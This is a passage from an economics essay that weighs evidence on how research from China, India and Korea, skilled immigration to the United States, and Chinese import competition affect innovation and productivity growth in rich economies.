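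The same exercise shows no significant discount for other leading chemistry countries, including Japan, so the problem doesn't affect all newcomers or all Asian countries. The discount may fade as a country's scientists become better connected, though the Chinese data don't show this yet.

American inventors also made less use of Chinese chemistry. In similarly matched samples, Chinese articles received 30 to 42 percent fewer citations from American patents. This result matters more for growth because patents are closer to products. It is also less precise, since 87 percent of the articles were never cited in an American patent. Matching can't remove every difference in quality, and results for elite chemists may not apply to computing or engineering.

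We estimated earlier that the world's pool of researchers is growing at about 4 percent a year and that Chinese researchers make up 30 percent of it. If we apply this discount and count each Chinese researcher as 72 percent of a researcher elsewhere, China's share falls to 24 percent and the pool grows at about 3.8 percent. Even a 50 percent discount would leave growth at about 3.5 percent. The discount therefore reduces the newcomers' contribution but does not come close to eliminating it.

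Counting China's citations to its own research makes its influence look larger than it is. In *Paper Tiger?*, Qiu and colleagues studied 3.75 million articles in 461 leading journals across 20 fields, and about 202 million citations to them from 2000 to 2021. Scientists everywhere often cite their compatriots, and a big country has more of them to cite. So they defined home bias as the share of a country's citations that come from home, minus the country's share of the world's publications. The publication shares below are calculated by subtracting home bias from the share of citations that come from home.

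| | Citations from own country | Share of world publications | Home bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 |

China had the largest home bias of any major country, both overall and in 18 of the 20 fields. Its home bias was already 28.5 points for articles published in 2000 and has grown since. When Qiu and colleagues reduced each country's home citations to the level its size would predict, China fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

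Foreign citations are a better measure of how much foreigners use Chinese work than home bias, which would rise if Chinese scientists cited one another more, even if foreign use stayed the same. In the same set of leading journals, Chinese articles averaged 39.7 citations each, about 17 of them from abroad, while American articles averaged 71.4, about 45 of them from abroad. The average American article therefore received between two and three times as many foreign citations as the average Chinese one. Part of that gap exists because more of the Chinese articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations.

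Qiu and colleagues suggest that favours and deference to powerful colleagues inflate citations within China. But they report in an appendix that the reference lists of Chinese papers favour domestic work about as much as the average country's do. Some of the bias may therefore arise because foreigners rarely cite Chinese papers, which would agree with what they found in chemistry.

Nearly three quarters of citations to Indian research came from abroad, so it does reach other countries, but India produced under 4 percent of the publications. India has probably contributed more to rich economies through scientists who moved there than through research done in India.

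Artificial intelligence is a useful newer comparison because China is very close to the frontier. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to identify AI patents and found 876,668 in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 in China from 2010 to 2023. China has recently granted more of them each year than the United States. Inventors in the two countries continue to cite each other's patents, with little sign of a split despite the political tension. Chinese inventors draw heavily on recent American work in core AI, while American inventors cite Chinese patents more intensively outside it. Inventors in the leading country can evidently gain from foreign research without being overtaken, but in AI more knowledge still flowed from the United States to China than the other way.

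### Memory chips, batteries and cancer drugs

Citation averages can miss cases where rich economies clearly gained from the newcomers' research. Three products show how this has happened, but they were picked in hindsight because they succeeded, so they don't show how common such gains are.

Samsung was catching up with foreign firms when it entered the market for memory chips in 1983, using a design licensed from the American company Micron. By 1992 it was the largest maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and was among the first companies to develop the next generation of chips. In 2013 another Korean firm, SK Hynix, produced the first high-bandwidth memory, which it had developed with the American chip designer AMD. This memory stacks chips on top of one another so that data can move faster, and American companies now use it in the processors that train and run AI models.

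Japanese firms and Micron were never far behind, so without Korean firms the world would still have had good memory chips, but somewhat later and probably at a higher price. The gain from Korean firms is the value of having the chips sooner and probably at a lower price, which is far smaller than the total value of the chips.

Lithium iron phosphate batteries went through the same stages over a longer period. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas identified the material in the 1990s. It is cheap and durable but stores less energy for its weight than the alternatives, and Western carmakers mostly passed it over. Chinese firms such as CATL and BYD made up much of the energy shortfall by finding ways to pack more of the material into a car. In October 2021 Tesla said it would use this type of battery in its standard-range cars worldwide, and in February 2023 Ford announced a $3.5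 billion factory in Michigan to make the batteries with technology licensed from CATL.

In medicine, the Chinese company Legend Biotech developed a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that re-engineers the patient's own immune cells. The general method came from American and Israeli laboratories. Johnson & Johnson paid $350 million up front for a share of the rights in December 2017, and American regulators approved the treatment as Carvykti in February 2022. In December 2022 the American firm Summit Therapeutics agreed to pay $500 million up front for rights to ivonescimab, a cancer drug that the Chinese company Akeso discovered. In a Chinese trial reported in 2024, lung cancer patients on ivonescimab went about 11 months before their disease got worse, compared with about 6 months on Keytruda, the leading American drug.

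All the Chinese examples date from 2017 or later. The data in the IMF's 2018 study and in Berkes and colleagues' productivity estimates end in 2014, too early to include them. The examples show that Chinese ideas can reach rich economies on a commercial scale, and that this has begun only recently.

Even if all these gains were measured, they might not appear in the growth statistics. Suppose Koreans find a cheaper way to make a phone, and its price in the United States falls from $1,000 to $800. Americans who buy one have $200 more to spend on other things, so they are better off. But real GDP measures what a country produces, and Americans are producing no more than before. Statisticians record the same number of phones bought and the same number imported, and the two cancel out. If an American firm imports cheaper batteries for its cars, its measured TFP doesn't rise directly either, because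 statisticians subtract imported parts at constant prices. GDP also leaves out most of the value of a longer life for a cancer patient.

TFP does rise when American firms learn from a foreign design and produce more with the same inputs, as Ford hopes to do with batteries. The studies of patents and citations are meant to measure this kind of gain. Americans also gain from cheaper or better imports. Goods imported from China and Korea were worth about 2 percent of American GDP in 2024. If new ideas in those countries made these goods 5 percent a year cheaper for the same quality, Americans would gain roughly 0.1 percent of GDP a year. The 5 percent is an assumption, and it is probably too high for clothes and furniture and too low for some electronics. A gain of 0.1 percent a year would be worth having, but it would barely show up in the productivity figures that the pessimistic argument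 relies on.

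## What happens when researchers move to rich economies

Ideas also reach rich economies when the people who have them move there. Researchers who move to the United States patent more than similar colleagues who stay at home, and most studies find they make the Americans around them more inventive too. The gains are smaller, and sometimes absent, where newcomers compete for a fixed number of jobs. The migrants would have done much of this work at home anyway, so the world gains less than the United States does.

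Migration gives the cleanest evidence we have on how much foreign talent contributes to a rich economy. When Korea trains more engineers, the effect on the United States is hard to isolate because many other things change there at the same time. But if one engineer moves from Munich to Boston, we can compare her patents before and after the move, and compare her with a similar engineer who stayed in Munich. The main difficulty is that people choose to move, often when their careers are already going well. Sometimes, though, whether they move depends mostly on politics or chance. Nazi Germany dismissed its Jewish professors, the Soviet Union collapsed to almost everyone's surprise, and the American immigration service has given out work visas by lottery.

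### The foreign-born share of American research

*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration* (Kermani and McQuade, 2025) reports that immigrants made up 23 percent of American scientists, engineers, computing specialists and doctors in 2016. For inventors, it summarises work by Shai Bernstein and colleagues, who linked patents to the first five digits of inventors' Social Security numbers, which show when the government issued the number. Someone who received one at 25 probably arrived as an adult. Between 1990 and 2016, people who had come to the United States at 20 or older were 16 percent of its inventors and produced 23 percent of its patents. They also produced about 25 percent of the most cited patents, so their higher output didn't come from lower-quality patents. The method counts people who immigrated as children as natives, so the full foreign-born share is higher.

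According to Prato's *The Global Race for Talent* (2025), the European Union, counted as one country, was the largest source of immigrant inventors, followed by China and India. In recent years, Indians have received roughly seven in ten H-1B visas, the main route for foreign graduates into American jobs, and Chinese citizens about one in eight.

Immigrants in the United States have gone disproportionately into new technologies. *Moving On* (2022) infers inventors' origins from their names, and estimates that the share with non-western names in American computing, semiconductors and digital communication has risen by more than 25 percentage points, to over 40 percent. In machine tools and transport the share rose by only 11 or 12 points, and European countries show no similar concentration in new fields. These figures overstate the foreign-born share because they include immigrants' American-born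 children. Still, Bloom and colleagues found that extra research yields the most in chips, so the newcomers were well placed to contribute.

### What a researcher gains by moving

Prato used the addresses on European patent applications to follow inventors who moved between the EU and the United States. She matched each migrant with an inventor from the same country who never moved and had the same experience and number of patents. The two groups had been patenting at similar rates before the move. Afterwards, the migrants filed about 0.7 more patents a year than the inventors who stayed, or 33 percent of the sample average of 2.1.

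Prato does not claim that moving caused the whole increase. An inventor with a promising project may move because of it, and would have patented more anyway. Americans who moved to Europe gained more (40 percent) than Europeans who moved to the United States (29 percent), which we wouldn't expect if America's research environment were the whole explanation. Prato thinks people move when they find a place that suits their work, and that Americans need an especially good match to give up the advantages of home.

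Agarwal, Gaule and colleagues used a better measure of early talent: scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Medallists who moved to the United States produced several times as much research as those with similar scores who stayed at home. Contestants from low-income countries published about a third less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Scores don't measure ambition, and the students who most wanted a research career were probably the most likely to emigrate. But ambition alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between those who moved and those who stayed.

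In a brief for the Cato Institute, Bernstein and colleagues report that immigrant inventors patent more than natives partly because, after arriving, they tend to live in highly productive counties and work in active fields of technology. These two choices explain about 30 percent of the gap.

### What other inventors gain

Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022), in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, studied inventors who died prematurely to find out whether immigrants make their colleagues more productive. They compared the surviving co-inventors with similar people who had not lost a collaborator. After a death, the survivors' patenting fell gradually and stayed lower for years. It fell by about 16 percent when the dead inventor was an immigrant and 9 percent when the inventor was born in the United States.

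From these figures they calculate that immigrants account for 32 percent of American innovation since 1990. The immigrants' own patents make up 23 percentage points, and the other 9 come from raising the output of American-born collaborators. The total depends a good deal on the method, since the 2022 version of the paper put it at 36 percent. Losing a partner also isn't the exact reverse of gaining one, because a team that has to abandon a shared project may suffer more than if the partner had never come.

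Studies of whole states and cities can include effects on people who never worked with an immigrant. In *How Much Does Immigration Boost Innovation?*, Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle (2010) used data on American states from 1940 to 2000. They predicted each state's immigration from where people of each origin lived in 1940, because immigrants may choose states that are already booming. If a tenth of Italian immigrants lived in New Jersey in 1940 and 50,000 more Italian graduates later came to the United States, the method would assign 5,000 of them to New Jersey, however well its economy was doing.

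Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle found that when immigrant graduates' share of the population rose by one percentage point, patents per person rose by 9 to 18 percent. Immigrants also patented at twice the native rate, because more of them had science and engineering degrees. If a quarter of adults are graduates and nearly all patents come from graduates, an extra percentage point of immigrant graduates patenting at double the usual graduate rate would raise the total by about 8 percent through their own work. Any further increase would have to come from spillovers, which would be small at the low end of the estimate and large at the high end. An earlier version of the paper (2008) reported positive spillovers and no sign that immigrants crowded out native inventors.

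Peri, Shih and Sparber (2015), in *STEM Workers, H-1B Visas, and Productivity in US Cities*, took a similar approach to 219 cities from 1990 to 2010, using where foreign scientists, engineers and programmers lived in 1980 and later changes in the number of visas. NBER's *Wage and Employment Effects of Foreign STEM Workers* (2014) reports that an increase in foreign STEM workers equal to one percent of a city's employment raised wage growth for native graduates by 7 to 8 percentage points. Native employment didn't change significantly, and higher rents offset part of the graduates' gain. Peri and colleagues conclude that foreign STEM workers contributed significantly to TFP growth in the average city.

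These results are probably a little too favourable. Cities with many foreign engineers in 1980 were often best placed to profit from the computer boom of the 1990s, with or without more immigrants. A city can also grow by drawing firms and workers from other American cities, which adds nothing to the national total.

Evidence from the expulsion of German scientists avoids some of these problems. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. By 1941, 93 of the 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares 60 fields of technology in which these émigrés patented with 106 fields in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, American patenting rose 31 percent more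 in the émigrés' fields.

To check whether the émigrés had picked fields that were about to boom in the United States, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when the chemists could not have been planning for exile. That raised the estimate to 71 percent, although estimates fell after allowing for each field's earlier trend. The growth came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields, and most of them had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. Inventors already in those fields did not become more productive.

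A 31 percent rise across 60 fields is a lot to credit to 26 émigré professors who held only 157 American patents between them. But they were part of a much larger group. Moser and colleagues found that younger German chemists, who had not yet become professors, worked in the same fields. The rise probably reflects the arrival of the whole group.

### When newcomers compete for the same jobs

The Soviet Union's collapse produced a much less encouraging result. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation and specialised in different fields from Americans. They published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After 1992, 336 of them moved to the United States. They were exceptionally good, and by 2008 the average émigré had published 20 more papers than the average American over the same years.

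Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians who worked in the Soviet émigrés' specialities with those who worked in other areas. Those whose research overlapped completely with Soviet mathematics published 0.13 fewer papers a year than those with no overlap. Over 17 years this came to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician published. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so their arrival had little effect on the total output of American mathematics.

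The most exposed Americans also wrote roughly a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the most cited tenth. This partly follows from the definition, since a Soviet paper that enters the world's top tenth pushes another one out.

The Soviet émigrés brought new ideas. American mathematicians roughly tripled the share of their citations that went to Soviet work. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had struggled with one problem for 20 years before a Soviet visitor helped him with it. But the number of jobs barely grew. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 percent of new faculty posts in 1991–92, and unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the newcomers, and all refused.

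Visa lotteries come closest to a true experiment. Companies can hire up to 85,000 new H-1B workers a year, and in 2005 and 2006 the government held lotteries among the applications that arrived on the day the places ran out. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compares the firms that won with those that lost. Each extra visa led a firm to employ about 1.5 fewer other workers. An extra visa had no detectable effect on patents over the following eight years, and for the smallest firms the estimates rule out an increase of more than about half a percent.

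Most of these visa holders were not researchers. The majority of applications were for systems analysis and programming, and the pay was closest to that of computer support staff and systems administrators. The result is therefore evidence about the typical skilled work visa, not about scientists.

The finding on jobs is also disputed. Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, studied the much larger lottery of 2007, which covered about 20,000 firms. They found that each win raised a firm's total employment by 0.83 workers, so it displaced only about 0.17 others. Winning firms were also more likely to survive. Doran and colleagues analysed the same lottery and found that each visa displaced about 0.75 other workers. Neither team had a list of the losing applications for 2007, so both estimated it from forms that employers file beforehand.

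Mahajan and colleagues then repeated their analysis with the 2020 lotteries, for which they could see who lost, and again found no significant displacement of native workers. This makes their estimate for jobs more convincing than that of Doran and colleagues. But they focused on employment, revenue and survival, so the study by Doran and colleagues remains the best lottery evidence on patents.

In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B applications for workers outside the country. Doran and colleagues estimated, imprecisely, that an extra visa raised a firm's annual profit by $3,000 to $11,000, so few firms like those in the visa lotteries they studied would pay the fee. If they are right, the United States would lose little innovation, but if Mahajan and colleagues are right, some small firms would grow less and more would close.

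### Why the findings differ

Much of the difference comes from whether the number of jobs could grow. University mathematics had a nearly fixed number of posts, and federal funding for the subject fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. A good émigré who got a post therefore kept someone else out of it. American chemistry, by contrast, drew in new inventors after 1933, and the cities that Peri and colleagues studied could create new jobs in growing industries. Talent seems to add the most where funding and jobs can grow with it.

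Results also depend on whose output a study counts. Moser and colleagues found no gain among established American chemists, and Borjas and Doran found a loss among established mathematicians. These findings are closer than the studies' headline results suggest. The studies differ mainly on whether new people entered the field, and in chemistry many did.

The effect of skilled immigration also depends on who moves. A dismissed chemistry professor and a programmer who wins a visa lottery are both skilled immigrants, but only the professor is likely to open up a new field, so we should not expect one estimate to apply to both.

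Finally, estimates for firms, cities and countries can differ even when all of them are correct. A firm that loses a visa lottery usually hires someone else, so comparing winners with losers measures how much better the visa holder was than the next candidate. It leaves out what happens if the visa holder later starts a company, or if the displaced worker invents something at another firm. City studies include some of these effects but also count growth taken from other cities. National estimates have to rely on models because we can't observe the United States without immigrants.

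### Moving a researcher and adding one

Studies of American patenting measure what the United States gains from an immigrant, not what the world gains. Suppose Prato's averages are the true effects, so that an inventor files 2.1 patents a year at home and 2.8 after moving.

| Change in patents per year | Home country | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing inventor moves to the United States | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.7 |
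| Someone becomes an inventor and stays at home | +2.1 | 0 | +2.1 |
| Someone becomes an inventor and moves to the United States | 0 | +2.8 | +2.8 |

In the first row, an American study would attribute 2.8 patents to the immigrant, four times the gain to the world. The third row probably better describes many Indian and Chinese scientists, who would have had little chance of a research career had they stayed. In that case the American figure is about right, but only a quarter of the gain comes from the move, and the rest comes from the person becoming a researcher.

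By a rough calculation, relocation to the United States alone could eventually raise incomes by about half a percent. The United States has about 1.5 million researchers. If 23 percent of them are foreign-born and each produces a third more research than they would have at home, the extra output equals that of about 115,000 researchers. That is 1.4 percent of the 8.1 million researchers in the main research countries, or about four months of growth in the pool at its current rate. Multiplying this 1.4 percent by a degree of increasing returns of one third gives the half-percent estimate.

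The estimate depends on what migrants would have done if they had stayed. If moving triples a researcher's output, as the Olympiad results suggest it might for exceptional people from poorer countries, the same calculation gives nearly 3 percent. Neither figure includes spillovers to colleagues. Both are level effects, and spread over fifty years the larger one adds only 0.05 or 0.06 percentage points a year to growth.

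Prato's model gives a similar figure by a different method. It implies that ending the movement of inventors between the EU and the United States would cut annual growth in both by about 0.07 percentage points. This reduction is permanent in her model, as in Romer's, but would fade in a semi-endogenous model.

### What the home country loses

The home country loses the migrant's own work but can recover some of the loss through people who keep in touch with the migrant. European inventors who moved still collaborated mostly with people in Europe. Prato found that inventors whose co-inventor emigrated filed 16 percent more patents a year afterwards than similar inventors whose co-inventor stayed. The increase remained when she excluded patents filed jointly with the migrant. Tabarrok concludes in *A Galt's Gulch for Talent* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that migration amplifies talent as well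 as relocating it.

In Prato's model, doubling the inflow of European inventors to the United States raises long-run growth by 4 percent (about 0.05 percentage points) in both places, but Europe innovates less and is poorer for a time. A European tax cut that ends the brain drain raises European productivity growth by 3 percent over the first 25 years and lowers it by 3 percent in the long run. European governments might reasonably prefer the earlier gain. Europe eventually benefits when its inventors leave, partly because the model assumes that technology invented in the United States reaches Europe in time, and partly because inventors pass knowledge between the two places. Losing some of that shared knowledge accounts for about half of the tax cut's long-run harm.

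*Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development* (Docquier and Rapoport, 2012) reviews the evidence on poorer countries and concludes that skilled emigration need not reduce a country's stock of human capital. The chance of a job abroad can persuade more people to study, and some of them stay. Emigrants can also help businesses at home, as Indians abroad did for India's software industry.

Some migrants return with new skills. Kermani and McQuade report that a third of skilled migrants go home within five years. Those who return from the United States to emerging economies earn about 8 percent more than matched colleagues who never left, and 13 percent more if they spent at least five years there. But relatively few Indians return, and returning emigrants contributed to few of the Chinese patents that Lerner and colleagues studied. Returning migrants have probably helped China less than its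 own universities have.

A sudden mass departure can do lasting damage. Moser and colleagues cite Waldinger's finding that German university departments that dismissed Jewish scientists suffered large and persistent declines in research output. Output fell because the departments failed to hire people as good as those they had lost, not because the remaining professors became less productive.

The United States also eventually loses about a quarter of the scientists it trains. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) reports that American patent owners accounted for about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to work these scientists did before leaving, and about half of the citations to their later work. The drop may overstate the American loss, because the share also falls when companies in the new country start citing the scientist more. Half is still a large share,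 and it is about the same as the American share of citations to other foreign science.

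## Larger markets and tougher competition from Asia

The countries that joined world research also became large customers and rivals of companies in rich economies. A richer Asia gives American drug companies more patients to sell to and American furniture makers cheaper competitors. Larger markets probably encouraged research in rich countries, while Chinese competition reduced it in the United States. By rough estimates the two effects nearly cancel, so they probably did not hide a large gain from Asian research.

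### Larger markets

One of Tabarrok's two reasons for optimism was that larger markets would make more research profitable. Suppose a treatment costs $1 billion to develop and earns $5,000 per patient after production costs. Its developer needs 200,000 patients to break even. If rich countries have only 150,000 patients, no company develops the treatment. If another 100,000 patients in China can pay the same price, the treatment becomes profitable to develop, and Americans with the disease benefit even if no Chinese scientist worked on it.

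In Marginal Revolution's *The Growing Market for Cancer Drugs* (2023), Tabarrok returned to his example of a market for cancer drugs eight times as large. He quoted a Financial Times article about the drug company AstraZeneca, which was attracted to China by its large, ageing population and its new biotech firms. That fits his argument, but we can't infer from one company how strongly research responds to a larger market.

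Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in the age of the American population to estimate how the number of new drugs responds to market size. As a large generation grows older, demand rises for the drugs its age group uses, regardless of scientific progress. They found that a 1 percent larger potential market for a type of drug led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs of that type, including generics. For non-generic drugs alone, the increase was about 5 percent.

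These estimates can't apply to a change as large as Tabarrok's. If each 1 percent of extra market brought 4 percent more drugs, a market eight times as large would bring about 4,000 times as many. When each drug costs a fixed amount to develop, a market twice as large can pay for only about twice as many drugs. The response may have been so strong partly because companies moved research from one disease to another, which adds little to the total.

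Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much smaller response. In their preferred estimate, a 1 percent larger market leads to about 0.25 percent more drugs with new active ingredients. An eightfold market would then lead to about 68 percent more, a large gain but far from proportional.

Basic science may respond even less to market size. Medicare Part D, a programme that began paying for older Americans' prescription drugs in 2006, enlarged the market for drugs, but Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found no effect on biomedical research over the following decade. Demand may therefore influence which discoveries companies turn into drugs more than how many discoveries scientists make.

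The market-size effect also overlaps with the growth of the talent pool. Chinese demand can lead to new ideas only by funding research, and the people who do that research are already counted as researchers. But Asian demand may support some research jobs in rich countries, so without the newcomers those countries might have had fewer researchers.

### Chinese imports and American patents

Competition could increase or reduce innovation. It cuts the profits that pay for research, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to improve, because a company with a comfortable lead gains little by replacing its own product. In a model by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, cheaper trade gives a company a larger market but also tougher competition, and the two effects on innovation cancel exactly.

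In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues tested how Chinese imports affected American patenting between 1991 and 2007. They matched more than 170,000 patents to 6,081 publicly listed companies. For each industry, they measured the growth in imports from China relative to American spending on that industry's goods in 1991.

Imports can also rise because American demand is booming or because American producers are failing for other reasons. To isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growing ability to export, Autor and colleagues used the growth of imports from China in eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan.

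A simple comparison shows almost no link between imports and patents. Computer companies faced a surge of Chinese imports and patented far more, while chemical companies faced few imports and their patenting stagnated. But both trends were already under way before 1991. After allowing for such differences, the estimated fall in patents was about 1.35 percent for each percentage point that Chinese imports gained. R&D spending fell by about 0.95 percent and worldwide sales by 0.8 percent. Much of the decline in patenting therefore went along with companies becoming smaller.

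Two checks make the result more convincing. Universities and government laboratories did not patent less in the same technologies, as they should have if the industries exposed to China had run out of things to invent. Imports after 1991 also do not predict a fall in patenting between 1975 and 1991, as they would if the exposed companies had already been in decline.

The losses were concentrated among weaker companies. Patents fell by about 2.4 percent per percentage point of imports at companies with less capital per worker than their industry's average, but hardly changed at companies with more. The fall in patents may therefore overstate the economy's loss of valuable ideas.

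### The opposite result in Europe

In *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found that Chinese competition increased innovation in Europe. They followed 8,480 companies that had patented at least once, across twelve countries. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, patents rose by about 3.2 percent.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen also studied Europe's removal of its quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing, which took place in two stages after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas had covered all women's dresses but only 5 percent of men's trousers, so some producers faced a much greater shock than others. Chinese imports of the affected products rose by 240 percent on average. Using only the differences in quota coverage, they estimated that the same 10-point rise increased patents by about 19 percent,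 though with a wide margin of error.

Productivity and the use of computers also rose in exposed companies, while companies with weaker technology shrank or closed. Altogether, Chinese competition accounted for about 14 percent of the growth in patents per worker between 2000 and 2007, and a similar share of the growth in TFP and computers per worker. But about 9 of the 14 points for patents came from workers moving to companies that already patented more and from other companies closing, which raises the average without producing new ideas.

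Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, re-examined the patent result using the same data. Many companies have no patents in a given year, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen added one to every company's count before calculating growth. Adding one distorts comparisons between companies with few patents and those with many. The distortion was large because recorded patents fall sharply towards the end of the data, where many applications were still pending.

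| Textile and clothing companies | Patents per company, 2000 | Patents per company, 2005 | Change | Change after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In industries with quotas on China | 0.72 | 0.04 | −94% | −39% |
| In other industries | 1.97 | 0.11 | −94% | −63% |

Patents fell by the same proportion in both groups, but adding one makes the companies exposed to China appear to have done much better.

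The original paper included a check with a statistical method that can handle zeros, which also gave a positive effect. Campbell and Mau found coding errors in this check, including that it still used patents plus one. With the actual number of patents, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With all the errors corrected, it was negative and significant.

*A reply to Campbell and Mau* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2021) points out that the criticism concerns only one of the three researchers' nine results. The findings on productivity, computers and the movement of workers to more advanced companies do not depend on counting patents. They remain reasonable evidence that Chinese competition made European industry more efficient, but the evidence that it led to more inventions is now weak.

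Autor and colleagues suggest how both studies could be right. More competition encourages closely matched companies in an industry to innovate to get ahead, but it may lead those that are far behind to give up. Other research has found wider gaps between leading and lagging companies in the United States than in Europe, which would make discouragement more common among American companies. Europe's trade with China was also more balanced, so the shock there may have been smaller.

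Autor and colleagues call this explanation speculative, though it fits their finding that weaker American companies lost the most. Helpman (2024), in *Foreign Competition and Innovation*, shows in a model that tougher foreign competition can raise or lower a large company's innovation, and that more and less productive companies may respond differently. Autor and colleagues also tried the quota method on American data and found a fall in patenting, so the choice of method alone doesn't explain the difference between the American and European results. But that test covered industries with only about 5 percent of manufacturing patents. The difference would also be smaller if the true European effect on patents were close to zero.

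### Can progress abroad make a rich country poorer?

Foreign competitors can also lower the price of a rich country's exports. *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson, 2004) argues that progress in China could permanently lower American income in this way, even with free trade and full employment. Samuelson was answering economists such as Jagdish Bhagwati and Gregory Mankiw, who he thought had made the gains from globalisation sound too certain.

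Samuelson's example has 100 American workers, 1,000 Chinese workers and two goods, which we can call aircraft and clothing. An American worker can make 2 units of aircraft or 0.5 units of clothing. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of aircraft or 0.2 units of clothing. Everyone spends half their income on each good, and Samuelson measures income by the square root of the product of aircraft and clothing consumed.

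Without trade, each country divides its workers equally between the two goods. Americans make 100 aircraft and 25 units of clothing, which gives an income of 50, or 0.5 per worker. With trade, Americans make 200 aircraft, the Chinese make 200 units of clothing, and the two countries swap half their output. Americans then consume 100 of each good, and their income doubles to 1.0 per worker.

| | Chinese aircraft per worker | Chinese clothing per worker | American income per worker | Chinese income per worker |
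|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Trade | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Trade, China better at clothing | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Trade, China better at aircraft | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In Samuelson's model, when China gets better at making clothing, Americans receive four times as much of it for the same aircraft. But if China gets better at making aircraft, it becomes as good at aircraft relative to clothing as America is, and Americans lose all their gains from trade, although they are as productive as before. In a less extreme version with three goods, China doubles its productivity in a good that both countries make, and American income falls by about 21 percent. Samuelson thought that the spread of American know-how had held back American growth in the late twentieth century.

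Trade economists mostly accept the arithmetic of Samuelson's example, but there are good reasons to think the actual loss is small. The example depends on China improving in goods that the United States exports. Until the mid-2000s, China's share of rich countries' imports rose fastest in toys, furniture and footwear, where cheaper supplies benefit American buyers. Countries that become more alike can also keep trading different versions of similar products, as Germany and France do with cars. Samuelson's example rules this out by assuming that the two kinds of aircraft are identical.

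Americans also export about 11 percent of what they make, compared with half in the example. If foreign progress cut the price of American exports by 10 percent relative to imports, the loss would be about 1.1 percent of GDP. Spread over twenty years, that would lower growth by less than 0.06 percentage points a year.

In addition, China's progress in the example is catch-up. Its aircraft workers go from one-fortieth of American productivity to two-fifths without adding to what Americans know how to do. If Chinese researchers found a better way to make aircraft, American companies could eventually use it too, because ideas are nonrival.

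Tariffs would not recover the loss, since Americans in the example are no worse off than they would be without trade. Samuelson warned that a country protecting itself from such a loss would often do itself more harm.

### Could these effects hide a gain from research?

Samuelson's effect could not hide a productivity gain, because it leaves TFP unchanged. In his example, each American worker makes as many aircraft as before but receives less clothing in exchange.

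Competition could hide a gain because it reduces research. In the study by Autor and colleagues, Chinese imports rose by an average of about 8.5 percentage points, counting both halves of the period. At a loss of 1.35 percent of patents per point, that implies about 11.5 percent fewer patents in manufacturing. Manufacturing produced 71 percent of American corporate patents in 2007, so the total would be about 8 percent lower. If TFP would otherwise have grown by 1 percent a year, and growth fell in proportion to patents, the loss would be 0.08 percentage points a year.

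Larger markets had the opposite effect. China, India and Korea now produce about 22 percent of world GDP, which makes the market nearly 30 percent larger than it would be without them. If all research responded to market size as weakly as Dubois and colleagues found for drugs, companies would produce about 6 percent more new products. That would add about 0.06 percentage points to growth, so the combined effect of larger markets and tougher competition would be close to zero.

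Both figures are crude. The first is based on a comparison of companies that were more and less exposed to China, so it doesn't account for researchers who lost their jobs and found similar work elsewhere. It also counts all patents equally, whatever their value. The second applies evidence about drugs to the whole economy. If research responded in proportion to the market, larger markets would add nearly 0.3 points, and the combined effect would clearly be positive.

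The estimated loss from competition is much too small to hide the gain that Jones expects from a larger talent pool. Even his lower figure of 0.2 points a year is two and a half times the loss. The loss is also less than a tenth of the 0.9-point slowdown in American TFP growth between 1995–2007 and 2007–19.

The loss may also have had little to do with Chinese research. European companies still had a large technological lead over Chinese ones when Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen wrote. Bloom and his colleagues found that imports from low-wage countries affected innovation, while imports from rich countries did not. Cheap labour and lower trade barriers drove much of the competition, so rich economies would probably have faced it even if China had trained far fewer researchers.

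## How much growth the larger pool added

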